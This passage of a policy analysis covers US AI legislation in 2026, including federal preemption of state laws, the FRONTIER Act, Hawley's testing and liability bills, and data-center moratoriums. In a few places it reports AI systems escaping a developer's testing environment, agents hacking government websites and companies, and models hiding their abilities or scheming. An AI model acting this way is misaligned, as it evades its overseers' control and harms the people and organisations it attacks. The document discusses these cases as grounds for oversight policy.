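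In exchange, the White House suggested federal measures on child safety, the effect of data centers on household electricity bills, and unauthorized AI copies of a person's voice or likeness. It opposed creating a new federal agency to regulate AI and did not ask for mandatory testing of advanced models. This might have been a fair exchange for a state mainly worried about children. But a state that wanted developers to plan for catastrophes, as Fiefia did in Utah, would lose its rules and get no binding federal ones on that subject, which made the offer close to the moratorium of 2025.

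Blackburn had released her own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, two days earlier. She accepted the president's demand for a single national rulebook but attached conditions that the technology industry had fought for years. AI developers would have a legal duty to prevent foreseeable harm to their users. The federal government, state attorneys general and private citizens could sue them over defective products. She also proposed ending Section 230, the liability shield for websites, and included the Kids Online Safety Act, one of the protections she had demanded in 2025.

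Blackburn's draft would take less authority from the states than the White House wanted. It would override state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and most state laws on digital copies of a person, but leave other general laws in place. She had fought the moratorium to protect Tennessee's law against voice cloning, but she cared more about protecting musicians than about keeping the state's authority over the subject, and a federal law would protect them in every state.

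The two proposals conflict most directly over liability. The White House wanted to stop states from holding developers responsible for other people's misuse of a model, while Blackburn wanted to give people more ways to sue. Her draft reaches at least step three on the scale of limits, but the White House framework reaches only step two, and only for child safety.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, Obernolte and Trahan published the first detailed bipartisan version of the trade, the Great American AI Act. They released it as a discussion draft, a bill circulated for comment before it is introduced. Two more Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and two more Democrats supported its release. In a joint op-ed summarized in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan argued that AI policy would last only if both parties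 wrote it.

The draft was 269 pages long and covered much more than safety. The table of contents in *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) includes research security, public data for AI systems and liquid cooling. The draft would also have extended a law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without risking an antitrust suit. Such additions can win votes, but they also give people new reasons to object.

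The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have enforced laws on the use or deployment of AI. For example, a state could have regulated how an employer used a hiring program, but not how the program's maker trained the model inside it. Roll Call described a document from Trahan's office that listed laws the draft would preempt, including a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data and part of another California law on marking AI-made content. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", a word the draft does not distinguish from preemption.

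In return, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. These would have contained much the same things as the safety plans in Utah's HB 286. The draft also set standards for audits and whistleblower protections. Fines could have reached $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules.

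In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Houchin gave the usual Republican case for preemption. She said a patchwork of fifty state laws would make the country fall behind China, and that the draft preserved the power of states and parents to protect children. That assurance addressed the complaint that had united most Republican opponents in 2025.

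The line between development and use is hard to draw in practice, so it is unclear whether the assurance would have held. Tennessee's voice-cloning law covers people who distribute or use a tool made mainly for copying voices without permission. A company could have argued that such a law regulates how it builds its product. A chatbot law might require a company to change the underlying model if nothing else reliably stops the chatbot from encouraging self-harm.

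### Objections to the draft

Safety groups objected to the preemption clause the day the draft appeared. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that existing state laws were a minimum on which legislators could build, and that the draft would turn them into a maximum. His group had already begun advertising against preemption in Trahan's state.

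Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, was less hostile. He praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it offered too little in exchange for preempting state laws. "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts", he told Roll Call, adding that states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection. A federal bill with stronger protections could therefore, in principle, satisfy him.

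A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, where Arnold and Bullock work, reached a similar view by different reasoning. It called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, and the first serious one to transparently and lawfully address the risks that prompted that month's restrictions on Anthropic. But it recommended that Congress not pass the draft as written. It favored a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers, and expected opposition from both parties.

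McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democrats' commission on AI issued a statement calling the draft not up to the task. Trahan had met resistance over preemption before the draft's release. More Democrats might have accepted preemption if the bill had done more for workers or consumers, but each such addition would have made it harder for Republicans who wanted light rules to keep supporting it.

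Republicans objected for two reasons. DeSantis disliked losing state authority, especially without strong federal rules to replace it, while some free-market conservatives disliked the federal rules themselves. The James Madison Institute's warning about federal review of models before release applies equally to a new office in the Commerce Department. A stronger federal standard might win over some Republicans who share DeSantis's objection but lose more of the free-market conservatives.

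### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23 the six sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act), and they were still promoting it in September. It derives from the Great American AI Act, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as legislative text for one part of the June draft. The sponsors left out the sections on the workforce and research and rewrote those on frontier safety and preemption.

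The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the same threshold as in Utah's HB 286. Its definition of catastrophic risk is also nearly the same as Utah's, and includes a model "evading control" by its developer. Larger companies have more duties, but every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model's capabilities, intended uses and risks at release, and must report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department.

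Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they do. A developer is large if, over three years, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Because the bill counts spending, it covers well-funded start-ups that have sold very little, which the June draft's revenue test would have missed.

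The strictest tier applies to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Each must retain an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The annual audit checks only whether a company has followed its own framework. The verification organization must also judge whether the framework is good enough, and it can demand unredacted company records at any time.

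Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, called the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier risks. He liked that it leaves technical standards to licensed verifiers, who can revise their methods as models change, instead of fixing the standards in law. One weakness is that companies choose their own verifiers, so lenient verifiers might get more business. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes conflict-of-interest rules to prevent this. The Commerce Department must also revoke a verifier's license if models it approved prove inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

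The standard that verifiers apply may matter more than who pays them. Under the bill, a developer has reduced the risk enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. A verifier might be able to roughly estimate a risk such as a new cyberweapon. But nobody can reliably estimate how likely a much more capable system is to escape human control, and a company can always point to large benefits, such as new medicines. Supporters of a halt would have little reason to trust this comparison.

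#### The power to stop a model

The secretary of commerce could also order a company to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". If a verification organization concludes that a model poses such a risk, it must refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and the secretary can renew it after making a new finding about the danger.

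A company that disobeys an order could pay up to $10 million for each day of the violation, and a person who willfully breaks one could go to prison for up to ten years. The developer can demand a hearing, where the government must justify the order. The developer can also challenge a final order in federal court, but in most cases it cannot challenge a provisional order before the final one is issued.

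The sponsors combined this power with limits on the president. No federal official, including the president, could use any other law to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to notify Congress of each order within three days and publish final orders, except for sensitive passages. These rules would have made it harder for the Commerce Department to issue its June letter to Anthropic, which the government never published, if officials had justified the letter by such a risk.

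This emergency power goes beyond mandatory testing (step four on the scale of limits) because the government could stop a company from developing a model further. It still falls well short of a halt, since an order covers only the models it names, expires unless renewed, and requires evidence that the danger is present or impending. Yudkowsky and Soares think such evidence might come too late, or not at all, if a model can hide its abilities.

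Even so, Obernolte, Franklin and Houchin backed a stronger federal power over AI than most of the Republicans who fought preemption in 2025 had asked for. Opposition to preemption is therefore a poor guide to which Republicans will support limits on AI companies. In June, Houchin talked mostly about China and the burden of state laws. But when the FRONTIER Act came out in July, she pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and said that incidents like it "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

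#### What the states would lose

The FRONTIER Act would preempt fewer kinds of state law than the June draft, but for longer. States could not impose new duties on AI developers covering the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, or the reporting of safety incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the intended targets. The bill drops the June draft's three-year limit, so states would get these powers back only if Congress voted to return them.

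| Proposal | What states would lose | What states would keep | Main federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March 2026 | Regulation of AI development; penalties on developers for other people's misuse | General consumer and child protection laws, zoning, their own use of AI | Child safety, electricity costs, copies of a person's voice or likeness |
| Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | Laws on frontier developers' catastrophic risks; most laws on digital copies of a person | Other general laws | Duty to prevent harm, liability, child safety |
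| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Laws on the use and deployment of AI | Public safety frameworks and audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, with no end date | General laws, protection of minors, rules for users of AI, government purchasing | Safety frameworks, audits, licensed verifiers, emergency orders |

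The bill would preserve most of the laws that Republican officials defended in 2025. It expressly protects state laws on minors, including age checks and parental controls, so Florida could still pass DeSantis's chatbot rules for children. It also preserves general consumer law, which would probably let Uthmeier's suit against OpenAI continue. California could probably keep its law on training data because that law does not concern catastrophic risk. The June draft would have overridden it. State attorneys general could opt in to receive companies' audit and incident reports and seek fines of up to $1 million a day under the federal rules.

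Fiefia would lose more than any other Republican, because the clause would keep him from reviving most of HB 286. On its face, the clause would not stop a state from banning the training of very powerful models, because a ban is not a disclosure, audit or reporting rule. Such a ban would face constitutional challenges, and no Republican governor is known to want one.

#### Where the bill stood in December 2026

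The House referred the bill, H.R. 9925, to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no sponsors beyond the original six. In mid-September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI but had no quick path to a law. Congress then left Washington for the midterm campaign without acting.

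On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The House is not known to have voted on either version by early December. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trahan would then have more influence over its terms than she had in July, after the change of control in Congress.

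### The governors' response

While Congress was away, the governors began to negotiate as a group. On October 1, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, a Democrat who chairs the National Governors Association, announced a bipartisan effort to write their own AI framework. His first Republican partner was Mike Braun of Indiana, the association's vice chair. Moore was reacting to the voluntary accord that Trump had just signed with technology executives. He called the White House meeting a "billionaire boys club" in ABC News' *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* (2026). He argued that governors could not wait for a president and a Congress that were doing too little.

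Utah's Spencer Cox, a Republican, and North Carolina's Josh Stein, a Democrat, joined Moore and Braun as leaders of the group, which they called the Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance. The name resembles the wording of Trump's orders and, like the Republican governors' letter of 2025, presents state regulation as compatible with the president's aims.

On November 22 the association published six principles. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘Humans must stay in control’*, reports that the governors want the federal government to handle national and international risks from AI development. States would protect their residents and govern the use of AI in areas that are already state responsibilities. The governors also want help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts, safeguards based on credible evidence, and rules that do not favor large companies over small ones. Their plan includes independent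 safety reviews of advanced models and would require developers to report serious breaches and safety incidents.

This division of labor is close to the one in the Great American AI Act. The governors accept that Washington should lead on development, and the sponsors of the federal bills accept that states should regulate use. The FRONTIER Act already includes two of the federal duties the governors want, outside reviews and incident reports. But in a television interview, the four leaders urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws and to work with the states on national standards. So they seem more worried about how far preemption would go, and whether Congress would consult them, than about having a federal standard.

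Some conservatives say the governors want authority over something they do not understand. There is some evidence for this. Moore admitted that parts of the AI order he signed in 2024 were "antiquated now", and few state governments have staff who could evaluate a frontier model. But the criticism applies more to a law like HB 286 than to the November principles, which leave the most technical work to the federal government. A governor does not need to know how a model works to decide whether a school may give children a chatbot. Cornyn has similar doubts about Congress's understanding of AI.

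### Which Republicans would accept the trade

Blackburn would clearly accept preemption in exchange for federal protections, since her own bill combines the two. But she wanted extensive protections. The FRONTIER Act contains neither her liability rules nor her protection for artists, so she might reject it as too weak even though its preemption clause is narrow.

Cox and Braun would probably accept a trade that resembled their own principles. Cox had defended state regulation in February, but mainly to protect children from chatbots. In November he said, "We don't have to choose between innovation and safety", in support of principles that made the federal government responsible for the risks of AI development. He seems to care most about keeping the power to protect Utah's children, which the FRONTIER Act would not take away.

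The positions of the rest of the seventeen Republican governors who signed the 2025 letter are less clear. A separate bill with hearings and a strong exemption for consumer and child protection would meet the objections they made then. But they never offered in the letter to give up any state power in return for federal rules, so any of them could oppose even narrow preemption without contradicting it.

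Hawley has already proposed mandatory federal testing, so a strong national standard would give him something he wants, but he would be unlikely to give up people's right to sue in exchange. Cornyn might prefer clear exemptions for Texas and as few federal duties as possible. If the sponsors made the bill strict enough for Hawley, they might lose Cornyn's support.

DeSantis has not made clear whether strict federal rules would satisfy him, and he will soon leave office. Rand Paul is the least likely to agree, because the FRONTIER Act would combine the preemption he already opposed with a new federal office.

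## Senator Hawley's AI bills and Republican opposition to data centers

Josh Hawley has sought more restrictions on AI than any other Republican who fought the moratorium on state AI laws. Since September 2025 he has proposed government testing of advanced models, new ways to sue the companies that build them, and limits on what data centers can add to household electricity bills. He said in Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) that AI companies were "getting a great deal" from the existing rules while workers and other individuals were in danger. In November 2026 he became the first Republican senator to call for a national data-center moratorium. Few Republican senators have joined him on advanced AI, but more have responded to anger over data centers, mostly with measures about prices.

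### Testing by the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on September 29, 2025. It covers any AI system whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the threshold that Utah's HB 286 and the FRONTIER Act later used. Those two bills put most duties on large companies, but S. 2938 has no revenue test. Its definition of a developer also includes anyone who owns or substantially modifies such a system. A start-up that adapted a large open model could therefore have the same duties as Google.

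The secretary of energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution before it took effect. This would stop the department from expanding its own authority. It could also leave the threshold out of date, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

The Energy Department, which already runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, would have 90 days to set up a testing program. Its staff would estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", which means deceiving the system's designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do. Hawley and Blumenthal also included a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition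 and "healthy labor markets", a danger that safety researchers seldom test for.

Testers would try to break through each system's safeguards, as skilled criminals might. Some of the testing would be classified, and the department would bring in independent evaluators where feasible. Each developer would get a formal report on the risks the testers found.

Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department requested for the tests. That could include a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers it learns in training, which are enough to run a copy of it). Until a developer complied, it could not give anyone outside the company access to the model, by sale or open release. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. The duty to take part would begin with the first steps toward a training run, so a company could also be fined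 for refusing to cooperate on a model it never released.

However, S. 2938 does not require a model to pass its tests. A developer that took part and handed over its materials could release a model even if it did badly, because the secretary would have no power to forbid the release. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a dangerous model. Hawley's bill is stricter in other ways, since government staff would do the testing instead of a verifier chosen by the company, and states would keep all their AI laws.

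The bill does not define the duty to "participate", so its effect would depend largely on how the department interpreted that duty. If a developer had to wait for the department's final report before releasing a model, a slow department could delay the release for months, since the bill sets no deadline for the tests. If a developer only had to sign up before release, the tests might finish after millions of people were already using the model.

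The definition of loss of control is also very broad. It includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", so read literally, it would cover a chatbot that ignored a request to answer in one paragraph. This breadth would do little harm while the results serve only as information, but it would matter more if Congress later used the definition to decide which models to license.

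#### What the bill would do about superintelligence

S. 2938 defines "artificial superintelligence" as a system that has, or could easily be modified to have, all three of these characteristics: it can work autonomously for long periods toward broad goals, it can match or exceed people at most kinds of mental work, and it might be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control. This is a lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence, because a system that only equaled people at most tasks could meet it.

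The bill would have the Energy Department assess for Congress how close AI systems were to reaching superintelligence or threatening human existence, but it would not ban such systems. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would also propose ways of "preventing or managing" its development, including "potential nationalization". Prevention could mean a halt, but nationalization would not necessarily mean one, because a government that owned the leading lab might decide to speed up its work.

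Within 360 days of enactment, the department would also have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, and update its advice every year. The recommendations would have to cover licensing and continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. Anyone enforcing a halt would need such monitoring to know who has enough chips for a large training run and what they are doing with them. The bill would therefore prepare some of the information and procedures needed for a halt, but leave the decision to a later Congress. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

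The libertarian magazine Reason argued in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) that this bill and a liability bill from the same week would set back American AI and the economy. A supporter of strong limits might instead worry that collecting the weights of the most capable models in one department would give foreign spies an obvious target.

The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted a "light" regulatory touch and had written a bill to let AI companies apply for ten-year waivers from federal rules. A year later, Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote. In September 2026, after AI agents had hacked into public websites, they wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Speaker Johnson signaled that the House would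 not act on AI before the election.

### Making companies pay for harm

Hawley's first liability bill, the AI LEAD Act of September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue when they cause harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. He introduced it with Dick Durbin of Illinois, the second-ranking Senate Democrat. A developer would be liable if its failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. Hawley said parents could use the law when an AI product hurt their children.

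On September 29, 2026, Hawley announced a second bill, aimed at AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks without a person directing each step. Developers had disclosed several cases of their most capable models hacking government websites and outside companies. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley's plan would make companies liable for recklessly designing an agent and users liable for recklessly deploying one. He also wanted to make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. He is not known to have published the bill's text by early December.

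Recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk, which is harder to prove than a lack of reasonable care. If Hawley keeps that word, a victim might win more easily under his 2025 bill than under the new one. At a Senate hearing the next day, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm recommended the tougher standard of strict liability, under which a developer would pay for the harm its system caused however careful it had been. Ohm also warned that hacking laws can be hard to apply to AI agents because prosecutors may have to prove intent, a test that legislators wrote for human criminals.

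Liability might slow some projects, because a developer that expects to pay for a break-in has a reason to test an agent longer or keep it off the open internet. But a company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit weakens as the possible disaster grows, and it has no force if nobody survives to sue. Liability is therefore a better remedy for hacked hospitals and banks, Hawley's examples, than for the dangers that lead people to support a halt.

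The announcement put Hawley in open disagreement with the president. Trump met AI executives at the White House the same day and called the voluntary commitments they had signed "morally binding". His March framework for Congress had also favored limits on developers' liability.

### The hearing of September 30

Hawley held the hearing in a Homeland Security subcommittee he chairs. He invited Sam Altman, who declined. The witnesses included Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Hobbhahn wanted the law to require evaluations while a company is developing a model and using it internally, and to require companies to preserve the written reasoning that agents produce as they work. The ban on deployment in S. 2938 would not by itself stop a company from using an untested model internally.

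The other Republicans who spoke did not take up Hawley's proposals. Rick Scott of Florida said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and that the United States had to stay competitive in AI. In 2025 he had doubted the moratorium on state AI laws because he wanted states to be free to "innovate", which is compatible with wanting AI companies to move fast. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears but talked about AI's uses in policing and the military, and did not want to "fall behind China".

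Ashley Moody of Florida was closer to Hawley. She raised fraud and harm to children, and asked the witnesses about transparency, information sharing and incident reports. Her questions suggest she was interested in step two on the scale of limits. The Democrats, by contrast, concentrated on mandatory safety standards, and Blumenthal used the hearing to promote S. 2938.

One subcommittee hearing is a small sample, but the sponsors of Hawley's bills show a similar pattern. The table lists the Republicans named when each bill appeared. Senators can add their names later, so some bills may have more sponsors now.

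| Bill | Date | What it would do | Republicans besides Hawley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | September 2025 | Require federal testing of advanced models | None |
| AI LEAD Act | September 2025 | Let people sue over harmful AI products | None named |
| GUARD Act | October 2025 | Ban AI companions for minors | Katie Britt of Alabama |
| GRID Act | February 2026 | Make data centers supply their own power | None named |
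| No Tax Breaks for Data Centers Act | September 2026 | End special tax breaks for data centers in low-income areas | None named |
| Bill on rogue AI agents | Announced September 2026 | Liability for reckless design or use | None named |

The exception is the GUARD Act, the bill on children. Besides banning AI companions for minors, it would make chatbots disclose that they are not human and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexual conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office. The committee's Republicans were evidently willing to restrict AI companies, and even to threaten them with prosecution, when the subject was children. S. 2938 was introduced a month before the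 GUARD Act and had still not received a vote a year later.

Republican leaders also disagreed with Hawley. According to Raw Story, Thune thought "light touch" regulation would eventually be necessary, and Johnson preferred a voluntary framework. Democrats praised Hawley's stance on liability, so he was isolated mainly within his own party.

### What people dislike about data centers

Many Republicans who have never taken a position on advanced AI oppose data centers. The most common complaint is rising electricity bills. Neighbors also object to noise, air and water pollution, and the loss of land. Some distrust the companies' promises of jobs, and many resent local officials for negotiating with developers in secret.

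In Texas, complaints grew after the industry began building on rural, unincorporated land. Lee (2026) writes in *Abbott slaps halt on Texas data center permits* that critics say data centers use scarce water and raise the price of power. Lawmakers from both parties have taken up these complaints.

#### The Texas moratorium

In November 2025 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, said he wanted Texas to become an "epicenter of AI development". By June 2026, with an election approaching, he was telling state regulators to make data centers pay the full cost of the electric equipment they need. On August 3 he stopped new data centers from connecting to the state's main power grid. On September 21 he ordered the state's environmental agency to stop issuing them permits.

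Both pauses depended on an audit. According to Cobler (2026), in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, developers had to tell the grid operator and the state water board how much power and water they would use, how they would affect local communities, who owned the projects and what tax breaks they would receive. "Simply put, Texans must come first," Abbott wrote. The order did not affect data centers already running or regulate what companies could do with their computers. Trump still criticized Abbott's change of course.

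The second pause lasted about eight weeks. Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a longer moratorium and predicted that he would lift his own after the vote. In mid-November his office told the environmental agency to resume issuing permits. Hawking (2026), in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*, calls this a cynical reversal. In Abbott's defense, he had tied the pause to the audit from the start, and his office reportedly declared the audit complete. But it is not clear what the audit found. The moratorium was also incomplete from the start. An automated system kept issuing construction permits for a month after the September order, and officials later had to suspend permits for 17 data centers.

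#### Rules on cost in other Republican states

Other Republican-led states have tried to set terms for data centers without pausing construction. Florida's May 2026 law makes the largest ones pay for their own connections and extra generation. Oklahoma's senate unanimously passed a similar bill, HB 2992, which would require large electricity users to pay their share of power and infrastructure costs and direct regulators to protect other customers (The McCarville Report's *Senate Backs Data Center Ratepayer Protection Bill*).

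Even a modest rule like this can fail. Kentucky legislators stripped data-center regulations from a bill as their session ended in April 2026. The sponsor, Representative Josh Bray, a Republican, had heard from many worried residents of two rural counties and insisted that it was "not a partisan issue". "I can't protect you from data centers", he said in WKYU's *Kentucky data center regulations stripped from bill as legislative session closes* (2026), but he thought the state could make companies build them "the right way" and keep residents from bearing the cost.

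### Hawley, Marshall and Husted

Republican senators have responded to the same anger in very different ways. Hawley posted a list on X of things Senate Republicans should do before they lost their majority in January, including imposing a national data-center moratorium, defunding Planned Parenthood and suspending the gas tax. His spokesperson said the moratorium should last until Congress passed a "bill of rights" with "guarantees of no rate increases", according to Merino (2026), in *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium*.

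Hawley had already written a bill that might satisfy much of that demand. The GRID Act, another joint effort with Blumenthal, would require data centers to have their own source of power, so that they could not pass the cost on to other customers. They would also have to publish their current and expected use of utilities.

Roger Marshall of Kansas would let communities decide whether to allow data centers, so a county that wants one could still have it. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that he said in July 2026 he would "certainly support" local moratoriums because "people in Kansas are on fire" about the issue. He has also criticized the tax breaks that data centers receive. His position resembles the defense of state authority in the fight over AI laws, but it applies to counties and towns.

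Senator Jon Husted of Ohio sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, which he presented as a way to make data centers pay for the power plants and lines they need. But the bill would only require states to "consider" setting standards for connecting large customers to the grid, according to a July release from Senator Husted's office (2026). A state could reject the standards after considering them and still comply with the law.

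The House passed the bill by a wide margin in September, and Trump said he would sign it. But Democrats blocked it in the Senate because they thought it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) reports that they blocked it again at the end of the month.

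Husted said his bill would keep the country "globally competitive" while protecting people from higher electricity bills, and he did not present it as a way to slow AI. Gabe Evans of Colorado, one of its two House sponsors, had urged the Commerce Department to act quickly against state AI laws. Evans evidently saw no conflict between protecting electricity customers and the federal push for faster AI. The two need not conflict, because companies will find it easier to build more data centers if voters stop blaming them for their bills. Britt made a related proposal in September, asking Congress to turn Trump's data-center pledge into law, as Everett (2026) reports in *Britt*.

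Of the three senators, only Hawley would stop construction nationwide. Matt Hasan, an economist and AI strategist whom Newsweek interviewed, agreed with him about the problem but called a national moratorium "a blunt and economically costly response". Hasan wanted developers to pay the extra costs they create. Hawley's GRID Act takes nearly the same approach.

### Would a data-center moratorium slow frontier AI?

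A county moratorium would have almost no effect on the most capable models, because a frontier developer that loses one site can look for another with enough power. It would give the neighbors what they wanted but probably delay the company only by months.

A statewide moratorium could do more, especially in a state as important to the industry as Texas. Before the September order, the Texas grid operator was considering requests for 474 gigawatts of power, more than five times its grid's record demand. Many of those projects will never be built, because developers often apply in several places at once. Still, closing Texas to new data centers for several years would force some large projects to start again elsewhere, and the best alternative locations might soon fill up.

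The actual pause was too short to test this. One of the first projects to get a permit afterward was a $24 billion SpaceX data center in the Rio Grande Valley, with its own gas-fired plant of about 750 megawatts. A delay of a few weeks makes little difference to a project of that size. Building a power plant could also let a company satisfy the demand behind the GRID Act and keep expanding, because a data center with its own plant need not raise anyone's electricity bill, although people nearby may get more air pollution. Finding turbines and fuel could delay some companies, but the richest developers can best afford the expense.

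Several states acting together would leave companies fewer places to go. When New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a one-year moratorium in July 2026, the industry feared other Democratic states would add restrictions too, according to *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026).

Only a national moratorium would block new data centers across the whole country, and it might slow frontier AI considerably if it lasted for years. Developers have made much of their progress by training models on more and more computers, which need data centers to house them. But the effect would be delayed because existing data centers would keep running, and companies could replace their chips with faster ones unless the law forbade it. Companies could also shift computing power from serving customers to training new models, and improve their training methods.

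Some construction would go abroad. Trump complained in September that Google wanted to build a "massive Plant in Finland" because American permits were too hard to get. The government could restrict exports of AI chips to American companies' foreign sites to prevent this, but a rule written to protect electricity customers would give it no reason to do so. Scott and Ernst's argument about China would also be much stronger against a national moratorium than against a rule on who pays for power lines.

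What its supporters want can be judged partly from the condition for ending each moratorium.

| Moratorium | Where it applies | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Abbott's, August to November 2026 | Texas | When the state finishes auditing power and water use |
| Hochul's, July 2026 | New York | After one year |
| Hawley's proposal, November 2026 | The whole country | When Congress guarantees that rates will not rise |
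| Bill by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, March 2026 | The whole country | After lawmakers write rules for AI |

Only Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, who sit with the Democrats, tied their pause to regulating AI. Sanders also has a separate bill with Greg Casar to ban superintelligence. The House Democrats who called on November 17 for a national moratorium were responding to a backlash over energy costs and the environment, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). So Republicans are not the only ones concerned about local effects.

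Supporters of a halt might still welcome such allies, because a data center that never opens can't be used to train models, whatever the reason it was blocked. But the alliance would probably end once the allies' complaints were resolved. Abbott let construction resume after his audit was over, and Marshall and Husted would have little reason to object to a data center that covered its own costs and had its neighbors' support.

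Hawley is harder to classify. He has investigated AI's "existential risk", and his testing bill raises the possibility of preventing superintelligence. But his office said the moratorium should last until a condition on electricity rates was met, rather than until Congress passed that bill.

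## Steve Bannon and the campaign to prohibit superintelligence

Hawley's testing bill would have the government study how close AI is to superintelligence. Steve Bannon has gone further by signing a public call to prohibit it, and few well-known conservatives have come as close to supporting a halt. But most advocates of a halt want an agreement with China, while Bannon wants to cut China off from American AI technology before the United States regulates its own companies. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, wants both a treaty and a law against superintelligence. No Republican appears to have cosponsored his bill.

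### The populist case against superintelligence

Bannon's show, *War Room*, treated AI as a moral threat well before helping to defeat the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. Its main voice on AI has been Joe Allen, the show's editor for transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. In his book *Dark Aeon* (2023), which has a foreword by Bannon, Allen describes transhumanism as a kind of religion whose followers hope to escape death, merge with machines and build something like a god. He sees those hopes as a rival to traditional faith.

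This objection does not depend on whether a superintelligence would obey its makers. By Allen's reasoning, people might be even more tempted to put their faith in a machine that worked perfectly. Progress in safety research would therefore probably not win him over, though it might persuade someone who only fears accidents. He also objects to brain implants and other ways of altering people, which a halt to more capable AI would not stop.

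Bannon often talks about jobs. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI would wipe out the entry-level office jobs that people in their twenties depend on, and he predicted that this would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign. A reporter for the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, made a similar prediction when she discussed AI with him. She expected people to demand government action once they realized they were about to lose their jobs, and she thought the whole country would sympathize with pro-family groups trying to protect children from AI (Perrotta, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*).

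A halt would only partly address the worry about jobs. Companies could keep replacing workers with existing models, and would probably get better at it. But a halt would keep more capable models from taking over the work that people still do better than AI.

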